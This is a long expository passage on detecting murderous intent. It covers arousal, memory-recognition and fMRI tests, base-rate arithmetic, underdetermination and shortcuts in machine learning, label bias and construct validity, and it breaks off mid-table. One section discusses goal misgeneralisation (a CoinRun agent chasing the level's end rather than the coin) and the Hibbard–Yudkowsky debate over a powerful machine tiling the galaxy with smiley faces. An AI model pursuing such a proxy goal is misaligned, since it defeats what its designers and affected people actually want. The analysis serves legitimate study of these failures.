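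Direct evidence about calm killers would have to come from readings taken just before real killings. Without such readings, nobody can say what proportion of murders a detector of bodily arousal would miss. Gelsen's figure of 30 per cent comes from a story, and no experiment has measured the real proportion.

Arousal has remained an attractive signal because instruments can detect it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum retell an old joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlamp because the light is better there. The polygraph has this problem, since the National Research Council found that the responses it records can come from fear of the test as well as from lying. The US Department of Homeland Security took the same approach to crowds in its Future Attribute Screening Technology programme, whose sensors were supposed to read signs such as heart rate and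 breathing from a distance and help screeners pick out people with "malintent", meaning an intention to cause harm. A traveller who is terrified of flying is also aroused, and more precise sensors would not distinguish his fear from an intention to cause harm.

### Recognition

Another approach looks for knowledge that only the culprit should have, instead of arousal. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, describe the usual method, the concealed information test. The examiner records electrical activity from the suspect's scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) while showing the suspect words or pictures. Most are irrelevant to the crime. A few, called probes, are details that only somebody who knows about the crime should recognise, such as the murder weapon. Others, called targets, are items that everyone tested knows and must respond to by pressing a button,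 which lets the examiner check that the recording works.

Examiners usually measure the P300, a rise in voltage 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful. If the probes produce a larger P300 than the irrelevant items do, the examiner infers that the suspect recognised the probes. Published studies often report accuracy above 90 per cent, although most of them come from one laboratory, Peter Rosenfeld's at Northwestern University.

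This test has an advantage over measuring fear, because in principle a calm killer would still recognise his own knife. But investigators can test only for details they already know, so the test works only after a crime. A positive result shows that a person recognises a detail, and he might recognise the knife because he found the body. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the killer may have forgotten the colour of the carpet or never noticed it.

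A further difficulty is whether a brain scan reveals what a person has experienced or only what he believes he has experienced. Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010) investigated this in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states and past experience*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Sixteen participants studied 210 faces for four seconds each. About an hour later, in a scanner, they viewed 400 faces, half of which they had studied. For each face, they reported either that they recollected studying it or that they judged it old or new, with high or low confidence. They were right about 70 per cent of the time.

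When someone calls an old face old, the truth and the belief agree, so a classifier could be picking up either. The experiment therefore depended on participants' mistakes, such as calling a new face old, where the truth and the belief differ. The researchers trained classifiers on different pairs of cases and scored each on the same scale as the Council's polygraph index, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

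| What the classifier had to tell apart | What differed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Old faces called old from new faces called new | Truth and belief | 0.83 |
| Old faces called old from old faces called new | Belief only | 0.75 |
| New faces called old from new faces called new | Belief only | 0.70 |
| Old from new faces, all called old with low confidence | Truth only | 0.59 |
| Old from new faces, all called new with low confidence | Truth only | 0.51 |

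The scans showed fairly well whether people thought they had seen a face. Classifiers trained on other people's scans did about as well, so this pattern seems to be similar from person to person. When people held the same belief about the faces being compared, the scans showed very little about whether they had really seen them. Even the 0.59 may reflect small differences in how familiar the faces felt. In later work, Rissman, Chow and colleagues still describe the brain pattern as a sign of the subjective experience of remembering.

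The comparison in the table slightly favours the belief tests. People were rarely confident and wrong, so the researchers could test for truth only with low-confidence answers, where brain signals may be weaker. When they restricted the belief tests to low-confidence answers as well, the scores fell to 0.67 and 0.66, still above the truth scores of 0.59 and 0.51 but by a smaller margin.

In a second experiment, seven new participants spent the first half of the scanning session judging only whether each face was male or female, so they weren't trying to remember anything. A classifier scored 0.56 at separating old faces from new ones during this task, which was not clearly better than chance, and 0.71 when the same people were trying to remember. A classifier trained on one task and tested on the other scored about 0.5. This kind of memory detector therefore seems to work only when the person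 is actively trying to remember, which limits its use on someone who doesn't want to help.

A brain scan might mislead a murder inquiry when the person scanned believes something false. An innocent man who has come to believe he was at the scene might produce a scan that looks guilty. A scan might also seem to confirm the account of a sincere but mistaken witness, although it would only reflect the same belief she had already reported to the police.

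### India's brain test

Courts used evidence from brain signals before this research. Rissman and colleagues report that a court in Iowa admitted evidence from a test based on the P300 in 2001. In 2008, an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her fiancé, Udit Bharati, partly on evidence from the Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature test, or BEOS.

Murphy and Rissman write that Sharma sat alone in a room, wearing a cap of electrodes, and listened in silence to statements that followed the investigators' account of the murder. The statements included "I had an affair with Udit", "I called Udit", "I got arsenic from the shop" and "The sweets killed Udit". A computer analysed her brain activity and supposedly detected "experiential knowledge" of what the statements described. Within six months, the same laboratory had supplied evidence in the murder convictions of two more people.

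Some of these statements could not have helped identify a murderer even if the test had worked perfectly. Sharma was engaged to Bharati, so she would remember calling him whether or not she had poisoned him. Only the statements about the arsenic and the sweets describe the crime, and a suspect may recognise even those because the police have already accused her. The term "experiential knowledge" implies that the test avoids this problem, since such knowledge would come from living through an event and not from hearing about it. People can usually tell their own experiences from things they have been told, but they sometimes make mistakes, and researchers are still studying how the brain draws the distinction. Rissman and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed study describing the BEOS method when they wrote in 2010, and outsiders had no published error rate to examine.

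Sharma later left prison on bail. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* that investigators may not force anyone to take such a test. Courts cannot admit the results of a voluntary test as evidence, but they can admit something that investigators find using those results, such as a hidden weapon. The ruling protects suspects from compulsion, but a voluntary test can still give a false result.

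The inventors of BEOS insist that it should not share the polygraph's reputation, because it detects memories rather than lies. Murphy and Rissman accept the distinction but think the effort to get memory detection into court is misdirected for now. They ask whether the method's limits are technological or biological. Engineers can build a more sensitive scanner, but it will not recover a memory that never formed or correct one that the brain stored wrongly.

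### Knowledge and recklessness

Even a test that showed for certain that Sharma bought arsenic would not show whether she meant to kill anyone with it. Murphy and Rissman give the example of a defendant who says he thought his gun was unloaded. If a test proved that he had seen bullets in the chamber, a jury might infer that he knew the gun was loaded, but the test would have detected a memory of bullets, not a past state of mind. When Murphy and Rissman wrote, nobody had tried to detect past mental states directly, and they did not see how anyone could.

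A person's present mental state is a more promising target. In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) tested whether fMRI could distinguish a person who knows something from one who is only aware of a risk, a difference that can decide whether a killer faces the death penalty. Jurors find the two states hard to tell apart, and in an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people who read descriptions of crimes confused them about 45 per cent of the time.

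Forty people lay in a brain scanner and decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Each trial showed them one to five suitcases, one of which held something valuable, and if they agreed, they would carry one chosen at random. They knew what they were carrying when there was only one suitcase, but had a one-in-five chance of carrying the valuable one when there were five. They also saw ten tunnels, and the number that were guarded showed the chance of a search. Half the participants saw the tunnels first, and half saw the suitcases first. The researchers trained a classifier on brain activity from when the suitcases appeared, using only trials in which the person agreed to carry one.

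For people who had already seen the risk of a search, the classifier distinguished one suitcase from five with 71 per cent accuracy. Only one in 200 models trained on shuffled labels did as well. Accuracy was higher for one suitcase against three (about 80 per cent), but only 55 per cent for one against two, not reliably better than chance. With two suitcases the risk was one half, the closest that any uncertain case came to certainty. Vilares and colleagues suggest that there may be no sharp boundary between knowledge and recklessness in the brain, although the law has to draw one.

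For people who saw the suitcases first, the classifier failed. It was right on about 32 per cent of trials, and no other comparison in that group beat chance either. These people saw the same pictures of suitcases as the other group and were equally certain about the contents, but they did not yet know how likely a search was. Their result helps to rule out the possibility that the classifier was only detecting the number of suitcases, which was a concern because activity in the visual part of the brain had predicted recklessness. But it also means that the signal depended on knowing the likelihood of a search, which is irrelevant to whether a smuggler legally knows what is in her suitcase.

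The order of the information changed behaviour too. When the chance of a search was 60 per cent, people who had seen the tunnels first agreed to carry the suitcase 40 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the others. Perhaps people don't work out any of the risks until they know all of them, in which case the second group was scanned too early.

Vilares and colleagues call it absurd to suggest that brain data could replace a jury's judgement of a defendant's mental state. They caution that their classifier chose between two states, and that the same brain pattern could appear in someone who is in neither, such as someone estimating the odds of an event with no legal importance. The participants faced no real risk of prison, and the instructions avoided the word "contraband" so as not to put off anyone who disliked breaking the law. To train the classifier, the researchers also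 had to know beforehand what each participant knew, which they got from the number of suitcases on the screen.

Distinguishing knowledge from recklessness is still some way from detecting an intention to kill. According to Rissman and Murphy (2024), researchers can now decode a person's intentions from the brain in a rudimentary form. These intentions tend to be very simple. *Looking for the right intention*, an article on neuroscience and law, describes a typical one as the intention to move a finger now, and raises the question of how such research could distinguish a serial killer from a lawful executioner. Both intend to kill, so even a perfect reading of that intention would not separate them.

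A brain scan may also detect an intention to kill that changes before the person acts. According to *Volition and control in law and in brain science*, most choices of action reflect both what happens in a person's brain and the person's surroundings. A man whose scan correctly shows in the morning that he intends to shoot his brother may give up when his niece opens the door.

A system that reads intentions may also need to be calibrated to each person. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) notes that a mental-state label based on neural signals can depend on the experimental task and on calibration to the individual. A laboratory can calibrate a finger-movement detector by asking a volunteer to move a finger fifty times. Calibrating a murder detector would require recordings of the person while he really intended to kill, and for most murderers no such recordings could be made before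 their first murder.

### Fifty murders and 365 million scans

Suppose engineers solved all of this and built a detector far better than anything in these experiments. A city of one million people has 50 murders a year, and the detector scans every resident once a day, for a total of 365 million scans a year. It catches 70 per cent of murderers in time, as Gelsen's watchbirds do, and gives one false alarm in every 10,000 scans of people who are not about to kill anyone.

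The detector stops 35 murders and raises about 36,500 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a thousand identifies a person who was about to commit murder. Almost all the alarms are false, even though the detector seldom errs on any single scan, because only about one scan in 7 million involves a person who is about to kill.

Acting on these alarms would be justified only if stopping one murder were worth giving about a thousand innocent people an electric shock. The threshold of 1 in 100, which treats a missed murder as 99 times as bad as shocking an innocent person, is about ten times the probability behind these alarms. To meet that threshold on average while still stopping 35 murders a year, the detector could raise at most 3,465 false alarms a year, or one in about 105,000 scans. For most of its alarms to be right, it would have to raise fewer than one false alarm in about 10 million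 scans.

The classifiers in the recognition and suitcase experiments were wrong on roughly one trial in four. Their tasks were quite different from detecting murder, so these error rates do not apply to it directly, but a watchbird with that false-alarm rate would strike a quarter of the city every day.

The calculation also favours the detector by assuming that the daily scan happens to catch a murderer at the right moment. Scanning more often would make that likelier, but it would also create more chances for false alarms about everybody else. Those false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly. If they were, each resident would have about a one-in-27 chance of a false alarm in a given year. But the same overall error rate, 100 false alarms a day or 36,500 a year, could also come from the same 100 people setting off the detector every morning because of a heart condition or an anxiety disorder.

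A second test could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. Suppose every alarm led to another test with the same accuracy, and the machine acted only when both tests were positive. False alarms would fall from 36,500 to about four a year, and murders stopped would fall from 35 to about 25. Most people would probably accept that trade-off. But two bodily signals are unlikely to err independently. A frightened man has a fast pulse and narrowed blood vessels for the same reason, so measuring both would mostly confirm that he is frightened.

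Testing fewer people helps more reliably. Suppose detectives have 100 suspects in a series of murders, of whom 20 are guilty, and use a much cruder test that catches 70 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the innocent. It flags 14 murderers and 8 innocent people, so nearly two-thirds of the people it flags are guilty, although its false-alarm rate is 1,000 times that of the city's detector. The results are better because the detectives had already ruled out nearly everyone in the city, which they could do because the murders had already happened.

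## How training examples leave the category open

Even if better sensors let every watchbird read a person's pulse, see whom he was attacking, and somehow know what he intended and whether the law allowed it, an algorithm would still have to work out from examples which of these facts make an act murder. A set of examples almost always fits more than one answer.

### Three rules and 100 people

Suppose the criminologists train a detector on 50 people who were about to kill someone in a rage, labelled 1, and 50 people calmly walking past a shop, labelled 0. The detector might learn to respond to high arousal, to violence against a living thing, or to the unlawful and intentional killing of a person. Each rule gives the right answer for all 100 people, but the rules give different answers for some people outside the training set.

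| Person | High arousal | Violence to a living thing | Unlawful intentional killing of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enraged killer (in training) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calm passer-by (in training) | No | No | No |
| Surgeon at work | No | Yes | No |
| Boxer in a title fight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calm hired killer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frightened bystander | Yes | No | No |

The arousal rule wrongly flags the boxer and the bystander and misses the hired killer. The violence rule, which is close to Macintyre's definition, flags the hired killer but also wrongly flags the surgeon and the boxer. Only the legal rule classifies everyone correctly, but nothing in the 100 examples favours it.

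Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*. Training error is the share of training examples that a rule gets wrong. It is zero for all three rules, so an algorithm that compared them by training error alone would rank them equally. A final test on more enraged killers and calm passers-by would not distinguish them either.

Many more than three rules fit the training set. Three yes-or-no facts can combine in eight ways, and the training set covers only two of them, all yes and all no. A rule can give either answer for each of the other six combinations, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. Each newly labelled combination halves that number. Adding the surgeon and the hired killer would leave 16 rules and eliminate both the arousal rule and the violence rule, but the criminologists would first have to think of those two cases.

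With realistic measurements, nobody could label enough combinations. In *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay on artificial intelligence, Yudkowsky gives the example of a black-and-white image that is 256 by 256 pixels. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images, and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into two groups.

### What breaks the tie

When several rules agree on all the training examples, the learner's own preferences must determine which one it adopts. These preferences are called *inductive biases*, and every learner needs some. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) attributes this argument to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A learner with no preferences could only repeat the answers it had been given and could not classify a new case.

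Mitchell lists several preferences that can help, such as knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the data came from, and a bias towards simplicity. In the murder example, a bias towards simplicity would probably lead the machine to choose the arousal rule, which needs only one number and a threshold, over the legal rule, which needs facts about the victim, the killer's intention and the law. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that the argument shows that some bias is necessary, but not that any particular bias is better than none.

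Statistical theory supports choosing a rule from a small class, because a very large class will contain rules that fit the accidents of the training data. But according to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), the theory does not identify which small class will contain a good rule. Smooth curves with simple formulas are a common choice, yet they work very poorly for a function that rounds every number down to the nearest multiple of ten, which a child could learn in a minute.

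The same paper argues that learning which sorts of rule to prefer, by noticing which have worked before, is just another learning problem. Its example is a population of creatures that each follow a fixed function and survive only if it gives the right answers. After three days, all the survivors answer 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. If the original population was a uniform sample of all possible functions, the survivors will do no better than chance on the fourth day, because the functions that passed the first three tests give every possible answer to the next one equally often.

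That result depends on the uniform sample. Real learners give some functions more weight than others from the start, and they often generalise very well. Learning from examples can therefore succeed, but success depends on whether that weighting favours the category the designers had in mind, and they cannot confirm this from the training score.

When several rules fit the training examples equally well, a random number can determine which one a neural network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers that set its starting state. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 classifiers were almost equally accurate, with an average of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily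 pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The researchers found something similar in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that again differed only in their random starting numbers, and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The versions' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions estimated risk about equally reliably on the four familiar camera types but differed noticeably on the fifth. A hospital could not have told from the standard test results alone which version would work better with the new camera.

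D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data. They distinguish this from a conflict in the data, where the wrong rule scores best in training. The table of 100 people is an underspecified case, because the legal rule scores as well as its rivals. If a detector learned the arousal rule, it would be because its training happened to favour that rule, and a second detector trained on the same people might do better.

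### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what makes the label true. D'Amour and colleagues describe a case that Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019, in which a neural network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink was a good predictor because it recorded a doctor's opinion, and the doctor may have known things the photograph did not show. But the network is supposed to help form that opinion, so in use there would be no ink yet.

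This is a conflict in the data rather than a tie, because a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse in training. A murder detector could develop a similar fault if its training footage came from police cameras that officers had pointed at people they suspected.

Shortcuts can also be optional. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from scratch, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They tested whether the resulting 100 models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other occupations. A model that had learned no link between gender and occupation would show no difference on average.

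All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the main task, but the correlation between their gender associations and the real percentage of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent while a similar correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. So the training data allowed the shortcut without requiring it, and it was hard to tell from the accuracy scores which models relied on it most. These models had 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the experiment does not establish how much larger ones would vary. But shortcuts still occur with newer language models, where some *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, have learned to detect trigger words instead of harmful meaning.

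The best-known story about a machine learning a shortcut is probably false. In Yudkowsky's version, researchers for the US Army trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified every photograph held back from training. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story might not be true and says he never found an original source.

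*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story, which differ in nearly every detail. The tanks may be Soviet or plywood, and the network learns to detect clouds, shadows or how the film was developed instead of tanks. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. An Army project from that period did look for tanks in aerial photographs, but its published method removed differences in overall brightness, and one of its researchers remembered it as a success.

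A similar story about a network that recognised wolves by the snow behind them is also misleading, because the researchers deliberately trained that network badly to see whether people would notice. The essay argues that brightness is unlikely to mislead modern image classifiers, partly because developers routinely vary the brightness of training images. The skin-cancer network, which did exist, is a better example than either story.

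### Who supplies the labels

So far every label has been correct. If the criminologists had to rely on arrests or convictions, some labels would be wrong. For example, a poisoner would be missing from the records if a doctor had written "heart failure" on the victim's death certificate.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram to sort out what can go wrong. In the diagram, Y* is the outcome that people care about and cannot observe, such as murder, and Y is the label in the records, such as a conviction. X stands for the measurements available to the model, Z for information that only the people involved had, and D for their decisions. An arrow from one of these to another means that the first affects the second. For instance, an officer's decision to detain someone depends on both X and Z and may change both Y* and Y.

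The diagram yields five sources of bias in the labels:

- *Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between Y* and Y, as when juries convict poor defendants of murder more readily than rich ones who did the same thing.
- *Intervention effects* occur when a decision changes the outcome. If police calm a man who was about to kill his brother, the records show a man who killed nobody.
- *Selective labels* occur when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome at all. Courts can observe whether a defendant is arrested again while on bail only if they grant bail.
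- *Selection bias* arises when those decisions fell more heavily on some groups than on others. Models that predict re-arrest do worse for groups that courts have historically denied bail.
- *Confounding* occurs when something outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. An officer may detain a man because of a threat he overheard but never wrote down.

Of the five, only measurement error affects tasks where nobody's decision can change the answer, such as counting objects in a picture. A watchbird faces all five because it acts on its predictions, as it did with the thief Dinelli.

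Selection alone could make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a country has 1,000 murderers, half of whom killed in a rage and half of whom planned the killing. The police catch 450 of the 500 who killed in a rage, who tend to leave witnesses, but only 150 of the 500 who planned it. Three-quarters of the 600 murderers available for study therefore killed in a rage. A detector that recognised rage perfectly and nothing else would identify 75 per cent of murderers in the criminologists' sample but only 50 per cent in the country. Gelsen's figure of 70 per cent could be too high for the same reason.

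If the criminologists knew these catch rates, they could correct the estimate by counting each convicted planner more heavily. But they would need to know how many planned murders had gone undetected, and their records don't include those murders. The error is worse if the comparison group of ordinary people includes uncaught killers, because the algorithm then has examples of calm murderers labelled 0.

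Guerdan and colleagues separate two steps that developers often merge. A *measurement model* estimates Y* from the records, and a *prediction model* learns to predict that estimate from X. Tests on held-back data check only the prediction model, because there are no records of Y* to compare the estimates with. Many developers assume that Y and Y* are the same.

The paper illustrates the gap with the *Oracle Test*, a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which we imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still be wrong. A model that perfectly predicted murder convictions would identify every innocent person whom a court was going to convict and miss every murderer who was going to escape conviction.

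Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues measured this gap in a real system, the one that used the cost of patients' healthcare as a proxy for their need for it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm had given the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5. Yet cost was an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. It was also convenient. Obermeyer explains in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost sums up a patient's needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning.

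Sometimes the only sign of a problem with a detector is that it performs badly somewhere new. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* mentions a widely used hospital system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. Alerts for a random 18 per cent of patients would have caught about 18 per cent of sepsis cases, so the system's 33 per cent was not much better than chance. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the fault lay in the labels, the sample or the rule.

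### Learning a goal

A learning system that acts on the world can learn the wrong goal, just as a classifier can learn the wrong rule. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system pursues something that coincided with the intended goal throughout training, and continues to pursue it competently when the two no longer coincide. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained system often ran past it and carried on to the end.

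The system could still clear the obstacles, and the researchers had rewarded the right thing, which was getting the coin. But reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward on every training level. A watchbird trained among enraged killers might likewise learn to calm people down, which would look like preventing murder until it met Greco.

Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about a much larger version of this problem years earlier. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) looked for a way to ensure that machines far more intelligent than people would be safe. He rejected fixed laws of conduct because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in them. He proposed instead to give the machines unconditional love for all humans.

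Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more complex machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machines had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing the machines' values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

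In a draft chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained in this way would treat a tiny picture of a smiley face like a human smile. If so, he suggested, a sufficiently powerful machine might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He discussed this alongside the story of the tank detector.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard (2006) said he had never proposed using the Army's kind of neural network. He argued that by the time anyone could build a super-intelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by molecular smiley faces. He also said he had already replaced the 2001 idea with a 2004 design, in which the machine would keep updating its ability to recognise happiness, guided by whether the people it currently recognised agreed with it.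 In *Reply to AIRisk*, also from 2006, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is different from knowing which of them belongs in a category. Any machine can tell two images apart by comparing their pixels. Suppose its training set has three smiles marked as positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as negative. Later it is given another smile and some molecular smiley faces. It could class only the new smile as positive or include the smiley faces too, and either choice fits every training example. The machine's choice depends on how it generalises, but the correct choice depends on what people want, and the new images have no labels to indicate it.

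Yudkowsky's other example is closer to murder. Terri Schiavo was an American patient with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. Yudkowsky argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder. No ancient Greek was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case did not affect how anyone would have labelled those pictures, and adding more pictures of ancient Greeks would not help. This is how open texture affects a learning algorithm.

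Hibbard was right that a capable machine could tell the faces apart, and Yudkowsky had not denied this, though the smiley-face story can suggest that he had. But Hibbard's reply does not fix the 2001 proposal. A machine built to seek smiles would still seek them after it learned that smiles and happiness are different. Yudkowsky thought that even a perfect concept of a human smile would lead a powerful machine to force people's faces into permanent smiles. He made a similar objection to the 2004 design, since a machine rewarded for agreement could manufacture things that resembled people agreeing. In September 2012, Hibbard wrote a note entitled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", which is included on *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, the web page where he lists his writings.

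### Having a concept and using it

Critics of Yudkowsky's essay argue that the enormous improvement in neural networks since 2008 counts against it. Networks have learned from examples to recognise human faces and produce realistic ones. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of making a chess program by showing a network winning and losing games, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a network trained on board positions. If asked whether filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces would make people happy, a modern language model will normally answer no.

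Critics are right that the number of possible rules, whether 64 in the murder example or vastly more for a small image, shows that a learner needs preferences but not that its preferences will be bad. If networks tend to generalise roughly as people do, most of the rules that fit the data will never be serious candidates. A language model trained on much of what people have written about killing starts with much better preferences than an algorithm that has only processed pulse rates, because its training text probably included many examples of surgeons, soldiers and hired killers.

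But a system can have a concept without training selecting it. Suppose a company takes a language model that can explain why a surgeon is not a murderer, and trains it on written descriptions of the 100 people in the table. The model has the concept of murder, but it also has the concepts of anger, violence and a case in which a jury would convict, and all four fit the labels. If training happens to make anger trigger the alarm, the detector will miss Greco, even though the same model could explain that hired killers are murderers.

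In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, more training data made image classifiers much more accurate on average but did not always make the choice between them less arbitrary. The researchers repeated their photograph test with 30 versions of a larger classifier that had first learned from a vast collection of other pictures. Average accuracy on pixelated photographs rose from 19.7 to 55.5 per cent, and the standard deviation fell from 2.4 points to 0.8. On photographs with altered contrast, average accuracy rose from 9.1 to 46.2 per cent, but the standard deviation also rose, from 0.8 points to 1.9. These experiments did not test moral concepts.

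Developers can avoid some of this ambiguity by describing the category in words instead of relying only on examples. An instruction to flag murder would probably keep a modern language model from flagging the surgeon and the boxer. It would not settle the disagreement about what murder means, because the model's training text probably includes writers who called the withdrawal of Terri Schiavo's life support murder and others who called it mercy. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) instead trains a set of different models that all fit the data, which at least exposes the choice between them.

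## Testing whether a detector tracks the concept

A high score on held-out examples does not show that a detector tracks the target concept, because the held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels and share their faults. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that an algorithm can pass such tests by predicting the recorded outcome accurately, even if it predicts the intended outcome badly.

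Weon and Kang (2026) give an extreme example in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*. They examined a score that compares the first 50 characters of two language models' replies to pick out requests that only one model refuses. The score had an AUC of 0.985 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) against a label based on refusal words in the same 50 characters, but only 0.592 against a judgement of the complete replies. Asked for the best way to steal a car, one model began "I cannot provide instructions" and the other began by describing a thinking process. The label based on refusal words recorded a disagreement, but both models went on to refuse.

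That result is fragile because it depends on how the judge classifies borderline refusals. Weon and Kang therefore ran a more controlled experiment on question answering, in which they varied only how much text the score and the proxy label used. With 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.184 higher against the proxy label than against the correctness of the answers. With 120 or more characters, the gap was never above 0.045. The score looked best against the proxy label at 50 characters, even though it predicted correctness no better than chance at that length.

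### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to test measurements of things they cannot observe, such as intelligence and anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called these things *constructs*. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the construct it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists should investigate it whenever no outside standard fully defines the construct.

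An outside standard may be no better than the test it is used to check. Suppose a psychologist checks a dot-counting test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, and the psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Performance on the dot-counting test may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening the blotter.

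Cronbach and Meehl recommended checking many predictions instead of one. In their example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit anxiety much better than ambition.

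The predictions come from what Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*, a set of laws connecting the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The network might predict that the brain wave the watchbird detects appears in a hired killer as he waits for his victim, disappears if he changes his mind, and does not appear in people running for a bus. People who reject the network have no reason to accept the validation. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggression and the other that it does not.

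Validity is also a matter of degree. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a test of creativity has a correlation of 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. At least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 squared) is then unrelated to creativity. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with solving a creative problem in the laboratory, roughly 36 per cent or more of the variation reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity is therefore probably between 36 and 84 per cent. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the 1955 advice to make such estimates, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

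### Convergent and discriminant validity

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske turned this advice into a procedure. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with independent measures of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* if it does not agree too closely with measures of other things. To check both, researchers must measure at least two traits with at least two methods, since measurements can agree just because they use the same method. In a 1930s study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

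Campbell and Fiske's minimum requirement is that a measure should agree better with a different kind of measure of the same trait than with any measure that shares neither its trait nor its method. They found that published tests often failed it. One was a test of social intelligence whose subtests covered memory, comprehension and vocabulary. Three of these subtests had an average correlation of only 0.28 with one another, but 0.33 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, even when the tasks were of a different kind. The test therefore provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

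The same procedure could test a brain wave that supposedly reveals an intention to kill. In this invented example, researchers record the wave in 1,000 people whom the police have brought in after threats of violence. Psychologists who have not seen the recordings interview each person about his intentions, and detectives separately judge them from his messages and purchases. The researchers also measure anger, fear and exertion.

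| Measure | Correlation with brain wave | Correlation with intent (interviews) | Correlation with intent (messages and purchases) |
|---|---|---|---|
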